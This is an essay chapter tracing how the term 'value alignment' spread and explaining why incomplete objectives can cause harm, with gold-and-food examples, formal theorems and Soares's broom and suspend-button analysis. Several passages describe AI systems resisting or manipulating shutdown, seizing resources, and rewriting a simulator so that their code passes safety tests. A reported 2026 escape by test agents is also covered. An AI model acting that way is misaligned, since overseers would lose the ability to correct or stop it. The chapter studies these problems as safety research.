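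This plain wording made the letter easy to sign, even for people who disagreed about much else, because hardly anyone wants AI systems to do what people do not want. The signers included the three founders of the AI company DeepMind; Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory; the neural network researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; and Hawking, Musk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Their signatures are good evidence that leading researchers were willing to publicly support work on safety, but not that they had accepted Russell's argument. Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, also signed, yet he and Russell were arguing in print the following year.

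Alignment does come up in the longer paper attached to the letter, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), by Russell, Daniel Dewey of FHI, and Tegmark. The paper begins with unemployment, the legal liability of car makers, autonomous weapons and privacy, and takes several pages to reach very powerful machines. There they warn that nobody may be able to write out human preferences explicitly across many domains, which would make "aligning" a machine's values with ours difficult. They put the word in quotation marks and cite two MIRI reports, so the paper probably took the term from MIRI.

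They used the law as an illustration. Nobody knows how to turn a whole body of law into a utility function, and even a literal version would work badly, because lawmakers assume that whoever applies the law will interpret it flexibly. This is a better example than a foolish wish, because generations of careful people have tried to write down what they want in statutes, and the result still depends on readers who share their background.

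The paper also borrows a distinction from software engineering. Engineers *verify* a system by showing that it meets its formal requirements, and check its *validity* by asking whether those were the right requirements. In an example from Russell's textbook, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible keeps emptying its container and cleaning up the same dirt. A proof that the robot meets this requirement would be correct but useless to the owner, who wants a clean carpet.

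Russell and his co-authors then admitted that nobody can verify the requirement itself, since there is no separate formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against. This is hard to reconcile with Russell's Edge answer of the same month, in which he repeated his call for intelligence "provably aligned with human values".

In the revised version that *AI Magazine* printed later in the year, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) kept the sentence about "aligning" but dropped a closing phrase about AI "aligned with human interests". In the conclusion, they rejected the label "anti-AI", which critics had attached to their agenda. At this point they seem to have cared more about reassuring colleagues than about establishing a term.

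### The cat in the oven

Russell was much more direct in an interview with Quanta Magazine at a physics conference in San Antonio in March 2015. He said the most convincing argument for worrying about very capable machines "has to do with value alignment", which he explained as the danger of a system that is extremely good at optimising a utility function that isn't quite right. Quanta published the interview in April with a subheading about keeping machines "aligned with human values", and Wired's website reprinted it. The interview gave general readers both the phrase and an explanation that didn't rely on the Midas story.

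Besides the paperclips, Russell used the example of a household robot that cooks the family's cat for dinner because the children are hungry and the fridge is empty. The robot recognizes that the cat is edible but doesn't account for what it means to the family. This example has an advantage over the paperclips because ordinary parents might well ask a robot to make dinner and would never think to mention the cat.

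It also makes the problem look easier to solve. Russell said that one or two such incidents would be enough to stop people buying domestic robots, so manufacturers would have a huge incentive to get human values right. He expected a "values industry" to develop to help them. That is plausible for kitchen robots, but the incentive depends on customers surviving the first failures, and the paperclip machine would kill everyone.

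When the interviewer asked what "provably aligned" meant, Russell called it deliberately provocative, because "provably" and "human values" seem incompatible. He suggested more modestly that, so far as our behaviour reveals our values, one might hope to prove that a machine would understand most of them. A machine that "got the basics right", he said, should not be able to do much harm. In November he had argued that a machine will often push whatever its objective leaves out to an extreme, which suggests that the harm could come from exactly the values the machine failed to learn. He did not reconcile the two views, though he asked whether more intelligent machines would need better and better value functions to fix the remaining gaps, and said he did not know.

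The cat example appeared in a headline in June 2016, when TechRepublic published Nick Heath's article "We Can't Prevent AI Changing the World, but We Can Stop Robots Cooking Cats". The article is among the earliest items on the news page of the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), which Russell started at Berkeley that summer.

### How four outlets reported the Berkeley centre

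Berkeley announced the centre on 29 August 2016. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, gave it $5,555,550 over five years. In *UC Berkeley — Center for human-compatible AI* (2016), Open Philanthropy explained the grant as a way to turn "AI safety research" into an established field that newcomers could enter more easily. Conn (2016), writing for the sympathetic Future of Life Institute in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, described the centre's subject as "value alignment". The centre's own name used a third term, "human-compatible AI", for much the same work.

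The launch is a fair test of whether the press picked up the new framing, because several outlets covered it within days. Russell laid out the argument there, so reporters did not have to work it out themselves. He dismissed the evil robots of science fiction and said the trouble was that machines take their objectives very literally. A robot might clean the bath with a white dress, as the Cat in the Hat does, because nobody had explained that a clean dress is worth more than a clean bath.

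On 30 August, the Guardian published Olivia Solon's article "The Rise of Robots: Forget Evil AI – the Real Risk is Far More Insidious". Its headline matches the new framing, in which AI is dangerous without being malevolent. Carmichael's article for Inverse, *How UC Berkeley's New Center Could Prevent a Military A.I. Apocalypse*, used nearly the opposite framing. It opened with institutions working to stop "malevolent artificial intelligence from destroying humanity", and returned to "malevolent A.I." in the last question about the centre.

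The military theme came partly from Carmichael's interviewee, Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell and one of the centre's lead researchers. When Carmichael asked him for the most likely doomsday scenario, Selman chose an arms race in autonomous weapons. That is a serious danger, but mainly a political one, because a weapon can start a war while doing exactly what its owner wants. Selman also used the vocabulary of alignment, saying that researchers could "align the interests" of AI and humanity. But a reader would not have learned from the interview how a machine without malice could have the wrong interests.

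Popular Science's *UC Berkeley Is Investigating How To Design Robots* presents the centre as an effort to make AI "more user-friendly" through robots that learn what people care about by watching them and reading about them. It mentions no malevolent AI and little danger of any kind. It includes Russell's remark that letting designers specify the values "would probably be a disaster" but does not explain why, so the magazine's readers were given the proposed solution without the problem it was meant to solve.

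The Los Angeles Times was the only one of the four to mention Midas. Khan (2016), in *Could artificial intelligence help humanity?*, began with warnings from Hawking, Gates and Musk that AI might overthrow humanity, and added that experts saw no prospect of this on the horizon. She then explained what Russell called the King Midas problem, which is how to get robots to understand what people really want when people are so bad at communicating it. In her version Midas starves to death, which suits Russell's argument better than Ovid's version, where he is rescued. Her explanation still makes the problem sound rather mild, because clearer instructions ought to fix a problem of communication, and she doesn't explain why an unclear instruction becomes more dangerous when the machine is more capable.

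Four reports on one event are too small a sample to show how the press as a whole wrote about AI. But they differ a lot for accounts of the same research centre, which suggests that access to Russell's argument was not enough to change what a journalist wrote.

Elsewhere, editors used the old fear to introduce the new argument. The radio programme Science Friday asked whether the warnings of "Elon Musk and others" about superintelligent AI would come true, before turning to Russell and the idea of teaching computers our values. Scientific American titled Russell's own article "Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?" and mentioned machines "whose objectives conflict with our own" in the line below. Someone who read only the titles would have missed how the debate had changed since the film reviews of 2014.

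### An argument about dates

The specialist press did not always do better. In autumn 2016, *MIT Technology Review* published an article by Etzioni complaining about news coverage of long-term risks from AI. He had asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, when they thought superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 responses, a 41% response rate. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity.

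Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years", and he objected to being counted among the unworried. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. By the same reasoning, they wrote, we should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They added that Etzioni could just as easily have reported that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. This is a little unfair too, since expecting something eventually is weaker than thinking it inevitable, but they were plainly right that predicting when superintelligence will arrive is different from estimating its risk.

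Dafoe and Russell preferred Bostrom's survey of the most cited AI researchers, which covered outcomes. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level machine intelligence would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Because "on balance bad" includes many outcomes short of catastrophe, the figure is less alarming than it first looks.

Russell and his co-author raised the argument about objectives only in the last paragraph of their reply. They wrote that the risk need not come from "spontaneous malevolent consciousness". It comes from deploying an optimisation process that is more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, and whose effects may be unpredictable and irreversible. They credited Wiener with stating the problem clearly in 1960. They did not use the term "value alignment" or mention Midas, perhaps because Russell thought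 a reply about survey data was a poor place for either.

Etzioni responded on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said that a recent White House report had eased his concern about the media. He did not mention objectives. Russell had restated the worry about AI two years earlier so that it did not depend on any forecast, but this exchange between two signatories of the same open letter was mostly about forecasts and how the debate was conducted.

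### What the White House heard and wrote

In 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy gathered opinions on AI, and MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints extracts from them. JoEllen Lukavec Koester of GoodAI and Andrew Critch of MIRI both used the phrase "value alignment". Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wrote of systems that are "aligned with their users' values". Stephen Smith, writing for AAAI, wanted AI systems to work "according to values aligned with prospective human users and society".

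Smith's submission is the clearest sign of this spread, because he also wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligent AI as Bostrom described it. People who rejected the scenario that had led MIRI to adopt the language of alignment were now using that language themselves. Smith asked for aligned values because he thought AI systems would soon be making important decisions, the more modest of the two reasons Russell had given on Edge.

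Other respondents were still arguing against the older fear. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that worries about rogue AI rest on the idea that machines can become sentient, and Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, doubted that a "runaway malevolent AI" was a real possibility. Pinker had made a similar objection in 2014, and MIRI and Russell had answered it within days. MIRI selected these extracts for their bearing on safety, so they probably make concern about alignment look more common than it was among all respondents.

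The White House released two reports in October 2016. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, officials described superintelligent machines as part of a "dystopian vision" in which people lose control of their destiny or die out. Like the 2014 Independent article, the passage concerns control and does not explain why machines would cause either outcome. The officials concluded that such concerns should have little effect on current policy, because the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified, but they recommended investing in research on longer-term capabilities. The report closes with a call for AI systems whose operation will "remain consistent with human values and aspirations", as the privacy organisation EPIC records in *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The officials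 expressed this hope about values without explaining how a machine could fail to meet it.

The companion report, NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, seems to have gone further. It set priorities for federally funded research, and its passage on teamwork between people and machines includes the requirement that they "share common goals" and understand them in the same way. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI 2022) quotes the 2016 plan as calling the design of "human-AI ethics and value alignment" into systems an open research area. On that evidence, the phrase entered a federal research plan as a topic worth funding about two years after Russell's first Edge comment.

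Press coverage had a different emphasis. Mlot (2016) reported the release for PCMag on 13 October, and Fox News carried the article under the headline "White House: We're researching AI, but don't worry about killer robots". The article opens with what the movies have taught us.

### Midas in December, Asilomar in January

In December 2016 the Future of Life Institute published "Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem", which finally linked the legend to the phrase "value alignment". The article presented Midas as the standard illustration of what could go wrong. For most of the previous two years, Russell had explained the idea to the public using examples about paperclips and a cat instead.

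A few weeks later the institute brought AI researchers and others together at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, to agree on principles for the field. The organisers kept only those that at least 90% of the participants supported. One of the resulting 23 principles is titled "Value Alignment". Under it, designers of highly autonomous AI systems should make sure that the systems' goals and behaviour align with human values for as long as they operate. Dropping the word "provably" probably made the principle easier to support. The principle does not settle what to do when people's values conflict.

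In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published a letter that asked only for AI systems that do what we want. By January 2017 nearly everyone at a conference it hosted supported a principle titled "value alignment". AI researchers had become willing to endorse more than before, although a fairly small circle did much of the promotion. The institute also welcomed the Berkeley centre and retold the Midas story, and its president, Tegmark, had written the research priorities with Russell and Dewey. The endorsements from AAAI and the federal research plan are stronger evidence of spread because they came from outside that circle. Neither required anyone to believe that a machine might one day destroy humanity.

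## Why would leaving something out of an objective do serious harm?

The researchers who endorsed "value alignment" at Asilomar did not have to accept Russell's reason for wanting it, which was a claim about optimisation in general. Russell wrote in 2014 that when a problem has n variables and the objective depends on only k of them, where k is smaller than n, an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

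Leaving something out of an objective can do serious harm when changing it helps the machine meet that objective. This usually happens because the omitted good and the machine's target draw on the same limited supply of land, money or labour, and the machine could use anything it leaves to the omitted good for its target instead. Since the omitted good doesn't count towards the score, the machine does not slow down as that good becomes scarce, which is when people start to mind most. If changing the omitted thing wouldn't help, as with the colour of the king's curtains, the machine usually has no reason to touch it.

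### Gold and food

Suppose a machine divides 100 units of a kingdom's labour between gold, x, and food, y, so that x + y = 100. The people's true utility is ln x + ln y. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more slowly as its input grows, so going from 1 unit of food to 2 adds as much utility as going from 40 to 80. The machine's objective is x alone.

| Gold (x) | Food (y) | Machine's score (x) | True utility (ln x + ln y) |
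|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 7.38 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 4.60 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 2.30 |

At the start, moving one unit of labour from the farms to the mine benefits people, because the kingdom has plenty of food and little gold. At 50 units each, the gain and the loss cancel out. After that, every move harms people more than it helps them, and true utility falls without limit as food nears zero. But the machine's score rises by exactly one with every move, so the harm can't be detected from the score.

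The harm the machine does depends on how many units it can move. If it could move only 30, it would reach the best possible division. If it could move 60, the kingdom would end up as well off as it began. At 79, people are starving. The objective is the same in all three cases, so early success is poor evidence that it is right. Worse, a king who has seen true utility rise from 7.38 to 7.82 has good reason to order a stronger machine.

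Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. In its usual wording, when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*), gives the example of a university department that counts publications. Research improves at first. Then the staff, who have limited time, stop caring whether their papers are original and publish many variations on one of them, so the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

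### The theorem

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expressed Russell's claim mathematically. Both worked at his Berkeley centre, and their paper opens with King Midas.

In their model, the world has L attributes that people care about, and people's utility rises with each of them. Each attribute also has a minimum value. A single cost function, which also rises with each attribute, determines which combinations are possible. The designer gives a robot a proxy utility function that depends on only J of the L attributes. The robot then changes the world bit by bit, by any route, until the proxy is as high as the cost constraint allows.

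They first proved that if the world settles down, every attribute the designer failed to mention ends at its minimum. Suppose an unmentioned attribute is still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy does mention. That would increase the proxy, so the robot had not finished optimizing. Russell had claimed that this often happens, and they showed that it always does under their assumptions about costs and utility.

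An attribute at its floor may or may not be a disaster, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. Their main theorem shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large if, for every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact (here, closed and bounded) set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. When this holds, then for any level of utility, however low, a robot optimizing an incomplete proxy will eventually bring people below that level if any one of the attributes the proxy omits has a low enough floor. They also proved that this guarantee fails without compactness.

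How much harm the machine does depends largely on the minimum amount of food it must leave. If the law guarantees the kingdom 30 units of food, the machine stops at 70 units of gold, where true utility is 7.65, and people are better off than when it started. With a guarantee of only one unit, true utility ends at 4.60. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) summarised the theorem as, roughly, the claim that an optimal agent can do arbitrarily badly if some part of the space is arbitrarily bad. That summary is fair, though it makes the theorem sound less impressive. The theorem also shows that no incomplete choice of attributes, however careful, keeps the robot away from the bad part. The NeurIPS meta-review was favourable overall but expressed doubts about how far the results apply to real systems.

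Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. True utility is the sum of all four attributes, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. In the simulation, true utility rises, levels off and then falls as the robot optimizes the proxy. If no attribute can go below zero and the proxy is the sum of its two attributes, true utility ends at about 14.1, compared with 20 for an even split among the four, which is a substantial loss but well short of a catastrophe. The example is invented, so it shows the mechanism but isn't evidence about any real platform.

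Neth objects that compactness is the wrong condition because it can hold even when the robot leaves people better off, as with the food guarantee. It also rules out any utility function with a lower limit, although a bad proxy could surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every possible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. If Actual Balance holds, the result about floors implies that a robot that fully optimises the proxy must leave people worse off than before.

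This condition is better because people can check it without mathematics. They can ask whether they would accept the least possible amount of something missing from the objective in exchange for as much as they liked of everything else. For food, the answer is plainly no. The result still concerns only where the process ends, and Neth is clear that it doesn't show how long the decline would take.

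### Three remedies

One remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper is to make the robot hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the gold example this would stop the robot altogether, since any extra gold means less food. It's also hard to hold many attributes constant when nobody has listed them.

They also considered letting people replace the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. If the robot may waste resources, the safest policy is to switch it off immediately. If it wastes nothing, people can guarantee improvement by choosing the attributes where a little more would currently do the most good, provided the robot moves slowly enough for them to keep up. This condition in the proof resembles Wiener's worry about the different speeds of people and machines. In their model, combining these updates with protection for the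 unmentioned attributes leads to the best possible state.

Neth points out that this combined method needs people to know how much every attribute matters in every state, but people use proxies because they can't measure this. He more modestly suggests stopping when life seems to be getting worse, though he concedes that the damage may show up late or have another cause.

### When the omission does no harm

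Russell's claim fails if pursuing the target does not use resources needed for the omitted good. If the machine digs gold with equipment that has no other use, on land where nothing grows, the kingdom keeps its 80 units of food.

Russell's claim can also fail when the objective asks for a limited amount. If the machine is told to get 60 units of gold, it stops with 40 units of food left, and true utility is 7.78, close to the best possible. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes the general point that Russell's claim is not obvious when the variables only need to reach plausible values. But as the title suggests, minimising variance can still be dangerous. If the objective rewards certainty about reaching the target, a machine that already has its 60 units can always hire another guard or count the gold again.

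Neth gives a case in which leaving food out of the objective is correct. If a unit of gold were always worth twice as much as a unit of food, the machine should use all the labour to produce gold. People need food, so nobody has that utility function, but many things that objectives leave out really are minor.

One exception is an omitted good that the machine needs in order to reach its target. Suppose hungry miners dig badly. With m workers in the mine and f on the farms, where m + f = 100, the kingdom gets f units of food and m × f ÷ 100 units of gold. It starts with 20 miners, which gives 16 units of gold, 80 of food and a true utility of 7.15. The machine still maximizes only gold, but it sends only 50 workers to the mine, because with a fifty-first, the added hunger would reduce the other miners' output by more than he dug up. The kingdom ends with 25 units of gold, 50 of food and a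 true utility of 7.13. The best division, with about 33 miners, would have given 7.30. The machine therefore does slight harm by sending too many workers to the mine, but no one starves.

This protection lasts only as long as the machine depends on miners who have to eat. Once it can build digging machines, the original table applies again, even though relying on the miners' need for food would have kept the owner safe with every earlier model.

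### How much would a safe objective have to contain?

An objective that leaves something out can do harm without causing a catastrophe. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) tried to prove that a sufficiently capable machine pursuing such an objective would cause one. They studied fixed "consequentialist" objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the machine brought them about.

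One example from Marklund and colleagues is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. It is scored on how few power cuts occur and whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. Then it rewrites the simulator so that the code still passes. This gives it an excellent score but makes a catastrophic blackout much more likely. The designers could forbid both tricks once they had thought of them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that nobody can list all such tricks in advance.

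To define a catastrophe, they compare two robots. One moves at random and ends up lying on the floor, which is useless but safe. The other is highly competent and pursues an arbitrary objective, so it may change the world beyond recognition. They call a result catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set between these two outcomes. The danger therefore comes from competence, as it did when Midas's wish for gold was granted.

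They then found that an objective must contain at least D/p bits of information about people's preferences to keep a fully capable machine above the threshold. D grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, and p is the highest chance, averaged over the environments the machine might face, that it can bring about any particular outcome. D is divided by p because the machine may not be able to reach a given safe outcome, so the objective must also rank alternatives. If each is within reach one time in a million, the ranking needs about a million entries.

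How demanding this is depends on the numbers. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, a world optimised for an arbitrary objective scores about 0.001, and p is one in a million. D is then about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, roughly the plain text of a novel. Marklund and colleagues get millions or billions of terabytes because they guess, without measuring, that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes.

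A bigger weakness is that the proof treats the value of each outcome as independent of all the others. Under that assumption, a machine that learned that one world without people is bad would learn nothing about other worlds without people. Human preferences don't work this way. Marklund and colleagues admit the limitation and prove a second version, in which similar outcomes form groups that share a value. But to keep the bound large, they assume that the machine can reach either all the outcomes in a group or none. That is hard to believe of a broad group such as "the power stays on and nobody dies".

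Their other theorem, "Goldilocks' Law", seems to deserve more confidence because it is a weaker claim. Under a mild condition, however little information people can supply, some objective will improve on the safe but useless baseline if the machine pursues it with limited force. AI developers already limit that force, for example by stopping training early or by penalising a model for moving too far from where it started. The theorem shows that a suitable limit exists, but not how to find it.

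### From a bad objective to a catastrophe

Russell's argument that catastrophe could follow relied on Omohundro's 2008 argument about instrumental goals. A machine that compares plans by how well they would achieve its goal, whatever that goal is, will usually rank a plan low if someone switches the machine off halfway through. Russell later gave the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't fetch it if it's dead. A plan in which someone changes the machine's goal also tends to rank low, for the reason Muehlhauser gave Kelly. Extra money, energy or computing power usually helps, and it rarely hurts because the machine can leave any surplus unused. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something counteracts them, not that the machine has feelings about them.

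In the gold example, the 100 units of labour were a fixed limit. A machine to which Omohundro's argument applied would try to raise that limit, perhaps by taking over a neighbouring kingdom, so the omission would distort the use of more than the original 100 units. The machine would also have a reason to stop the king from interrupting it when he wanted bread, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive remedy depends on such interruptions.

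Russell stated this step without the qualifier "often". He applied it to "any sufficiently capable intelligent system", as quoted in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*. A lot depends on "sufficiently capable", because the machine has to foresee that someone might switch it off, plan far enough ahead for extra resources to be useful, and have some way of getting them. Lanier's point about actuators applies here.

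Even then, wanting resources does not imply taking them by force. Money helps people do almost anything they want, and most people earn it. A machine would have the same reason to trade as long as seizing resources was riskier or used up more of them. Catastrophe follows only if the machine, or a group of machines, can evade or overpower everyone who would object. The argument is also strongest for open-ended goals, since a robot that has delivered the coffee has little use for more resources.

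The best objection to Omohundro is that he showed what would be useful to a machine that considers every available plan and chooses purely by outcome, and engineers may never build such a machine. His claim covers "almost any goal", but designers do not pick goals at random. A system trained to act as a conscientious assistant would might never consider seizing a data centre, much as most people never seriously consider robbing a bank, however useful the money would be. Marklund and colleagues similarly distinguish objectives that score outcomes from those that score actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate people.

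In reply, Marklund and colleagues note that much of the promise of very capable machines is that they could do what nobody yet knows how to do. Designers can't show a machine how to cure cancer, so they can only reward it for finding a cure. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to build the kind of machine Omohundro described, whether or not today's systems are like that.

Some recent evidence also counts against the objection. In August 2026, researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, reported on OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said in an interview the next month that the agents had worked hard to get better internet infrastructure because it might be generally useful to them. This is very close to what Omohundro predicted. But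 the agents were being tested on breaking into computer systems, so their behavior is weaker evidence about a machine asked to fetch coffee.

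## Why not just give the machine good goals?

The obvious remedy for a king's objective that starves the kingdom by leaving out food is to add food. Russell met so many quick replies to his argument that he collected them on his lecture slides. The 2016 slides list nine under the heading "Reasons not to pay attention". Some are about timing or politics: superintelligence will never arrive, it is too soon to worry, nobody can control research, and the people who worry are Luddites. Others are about the machine: its makers should not give it explicit goals, they should leave out "human" goals such as self-preservation, people and machines should work in teams, and the machine can always be switched off. Russell answered each in a line or two. A few months later, he repeated the list in *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017) and added another reply, that people should not mention risks because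 doing so might be bad for funding.

Neither list names anyone or includes "just don't give it bad goals" in those words, but Russell later attributed versions of that reply to Pinker and LeCun. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell wrote that Pinker believes all will be well if designers leave out certain kinds of objective. In a conversation with Pinker, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020), Russell recalled LeCun saying that only someone "extremely stupid" would put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. Pinker, LeCun and several other scientists also made their case in their own words, and some of their arguments are much better than others. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) quotes Russell's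 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, as saying that there may be reasonable objections but "I have yet to see such an objection," which is unfair to at least one of these arguments.

### "Nothing comes out which has not been put in"

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the checkers program that Wiener had used as evidence in May 1960, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that "a machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," and that it has no will of its own (Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He also wrote that, "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in," except in the occasional malfunction (Pessimists Archive, *The Original AI Doomer*). He argued that any intentions a machine seemed to have were either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer had specified. He thought that anyone who believed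 otherwise had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

If Samuel was right, a machine that does harm is carrying out a bad instruction, and its makers need only write a better one.

He was right about the machine, but Wiener had already accepted most of this argument. Pessimists Archive recounts that in a 1949 article, which *The New York Times* never printed, Wiener warned that machines would do what people asked for rather than what they should have asked for. The danger he described comes from obedience, as it did for Midas, who nearly died because his wish was granted exactly as he made it.

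The phrase "put in" can mean two things. Samuel put into his program the rules of checkers and a method for learning from past games. He did not put in the moves that beat him, since he could have answered them if he had known them. Similarly, a designer can write every word of an objective without foreseeing how a machine will achieve it. Nearly fifty years before Omohundro's paper on instrumental goals, Samuel described them fairly well in his phrase about subsidiary intentions. Nobody has to program a machine to stay switched on if it can derive that aim from the one it already has. Samuel apparently found the derivation reassuring because it starts with a human being.

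His reply does work against stories in which machines rebel, and the people most worried about AI say the same thing. Soares (2017), then the executive director of MIRI, wrote in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* that the idea of a system breaking free of its source code is "just confused", because the system is its source code.

Samuel never accepted Wiener's view. Commenting on an earlier Wiener article in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called the later warnings an "almost paranoid obsession" and the fears "largely unjustified". That was a reasonable verdict for the computers of 1981, but they had very few ways of doing anything. Wiener had been calm about computers in 1952, partly because he thought they would always be far less complex than a brain. Samuel remained calm even though he pointed out in the same comments that chips were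 about to hold a million circuit elements per square centimetre, which removed Wiener's reason for calm.

### Filling a cauldron

LeCun proposed adding safeguards to the machine's objective. In October 2019 he argued about AI risk on Facebook with Russell, Bengio and others, and an online forum preserved the exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives "without some safeguard terms in the objective". He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, but nobody would build such a car.

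Soares had tried adding safeguard terms two years earlier, in a talk at Google. He used the sorcerer's apprentice story from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. In Soares's retelling, Mickey writes a program that gives a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. The program estimates the expected score of each action available to the broom and chooses one that scores highly.

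The broom floods the workshop because its score doesn't depend on whether the floor stays dry. Mickey can subtract points for a wet floor, but then he also has to think of everything else in the workshop that the broom could damage.

Russell gave Pinker a good reason to expect that a list of human values will never be complete. People who write such lists tend to include the things people argue about, such as whether to spend money on schools or hospitals. They leave out the colour of the sky because nobody can change it, so nobody has had to say that they would hate it to be orange with pink stripes. A machine that could change it would need that preference on its list. A list that is good enough for a weak machine may therefore be too short for a powerful one, even if it was complete when written.

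Suppose that Mickey does manage to protect everything in the workshop. The broom will still never finish the job, even though the highest possible score is 1, because it is maximising its *expected* score. Like the machine that could always count its 60 units of gold again, it can never be quite certain that it has succeeded. If it is 99.9% sure and has resources to spare, it will use them to become a little surer, since there might be a slow leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim.

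So Mickey adds a suspend button and changes the program so that once someone presses it, the broom scores 1 for being suspended instead. Soares first points out that the broom could build a second broom to carry the water and then suspend itself. Even if Mickey closes that loophole, a worse problem remains. Suppose the broom thinks it has a 95% chance of filling the cauldron and is certain it can suspend itself. Its expected score is 0.95 if nobody presses the button and 1 if somebody does, so it has a reason to frighten Mickey into pressing the button. If suspending itself were harder than filling the cauldron, it would have a reason to keep him away from the button.

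The natural fix is to adjust the two scores so that the broom expects the same score whether or not Mickey presses the button, and so gains nothing by influencing him. But whatever the chance of a press, each plan's expected score now equals its score if nobody presses, so the broom ranks its plans exactly as it would if a press were impossible. It will leave the button alone, but it will also approve a software update that deletes the button's code as useless, or build helpers that ignore the button. Soares wanted a design in which Mickey could switch between the two objectives, the broom had no reason to influence his choice, and it had a reason to keep the switch working. He reported in 2017 that nobody had found a design that met all three conditions.

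| Mickey's patch | What goes wrong next |
|---|---|
| Score 1 for a full cauldron | The broom floods the workshop |
| Subtract points for each kind of damage he can think of | The list is incomplete, and the broom keeps working to become more certain |
| Score 1 for being suspended after a press | The broom tries to cause or prevent the press |
| Make both cases worth the same | The broom has no reason to keep the button working |

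The cauldron example does not prove that every patch must fail, since the same person wrote the patches and found the holes in them. It also assumes a broom capable of planning to build an accomplice, which a household appliance cannot do. Soares limited his claim about shutdown to systems that are "sufficiently good at modeling their environment", and engineers routinely and successfully add missing constraints to ordinary machines. The example does show that "add the missing constraint" is not a single step, because the later patches fail for reasons unrelated to neglect of the floor.

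LeCun made a better argument than the one about brakes when he wrote that one would have to be "rather incompetent" not to have a way of adding new terms to the objective once bad behaviour appeared. He pointed out that people already use education and law to correct one another's objectives, and argued that machines should be easier to correct because their makers can change the objective directly. On this view, designers can leave some problems unforeseen as long as they notice and fix them in time.

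He gave his own employer as an example. Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and about two years earlier it had stopped using the time people spent in the app. Russell pounced. Facebook had stopped because clicks were the wrong objective, he wrote, so its engineers had put a wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, which was exactly what LeCun had said only a stupid person would do. (When Russell retold the story to Pinker the next year, LeCun himself supplied the reason. In the posted transcript it is Russell who supplies it.)

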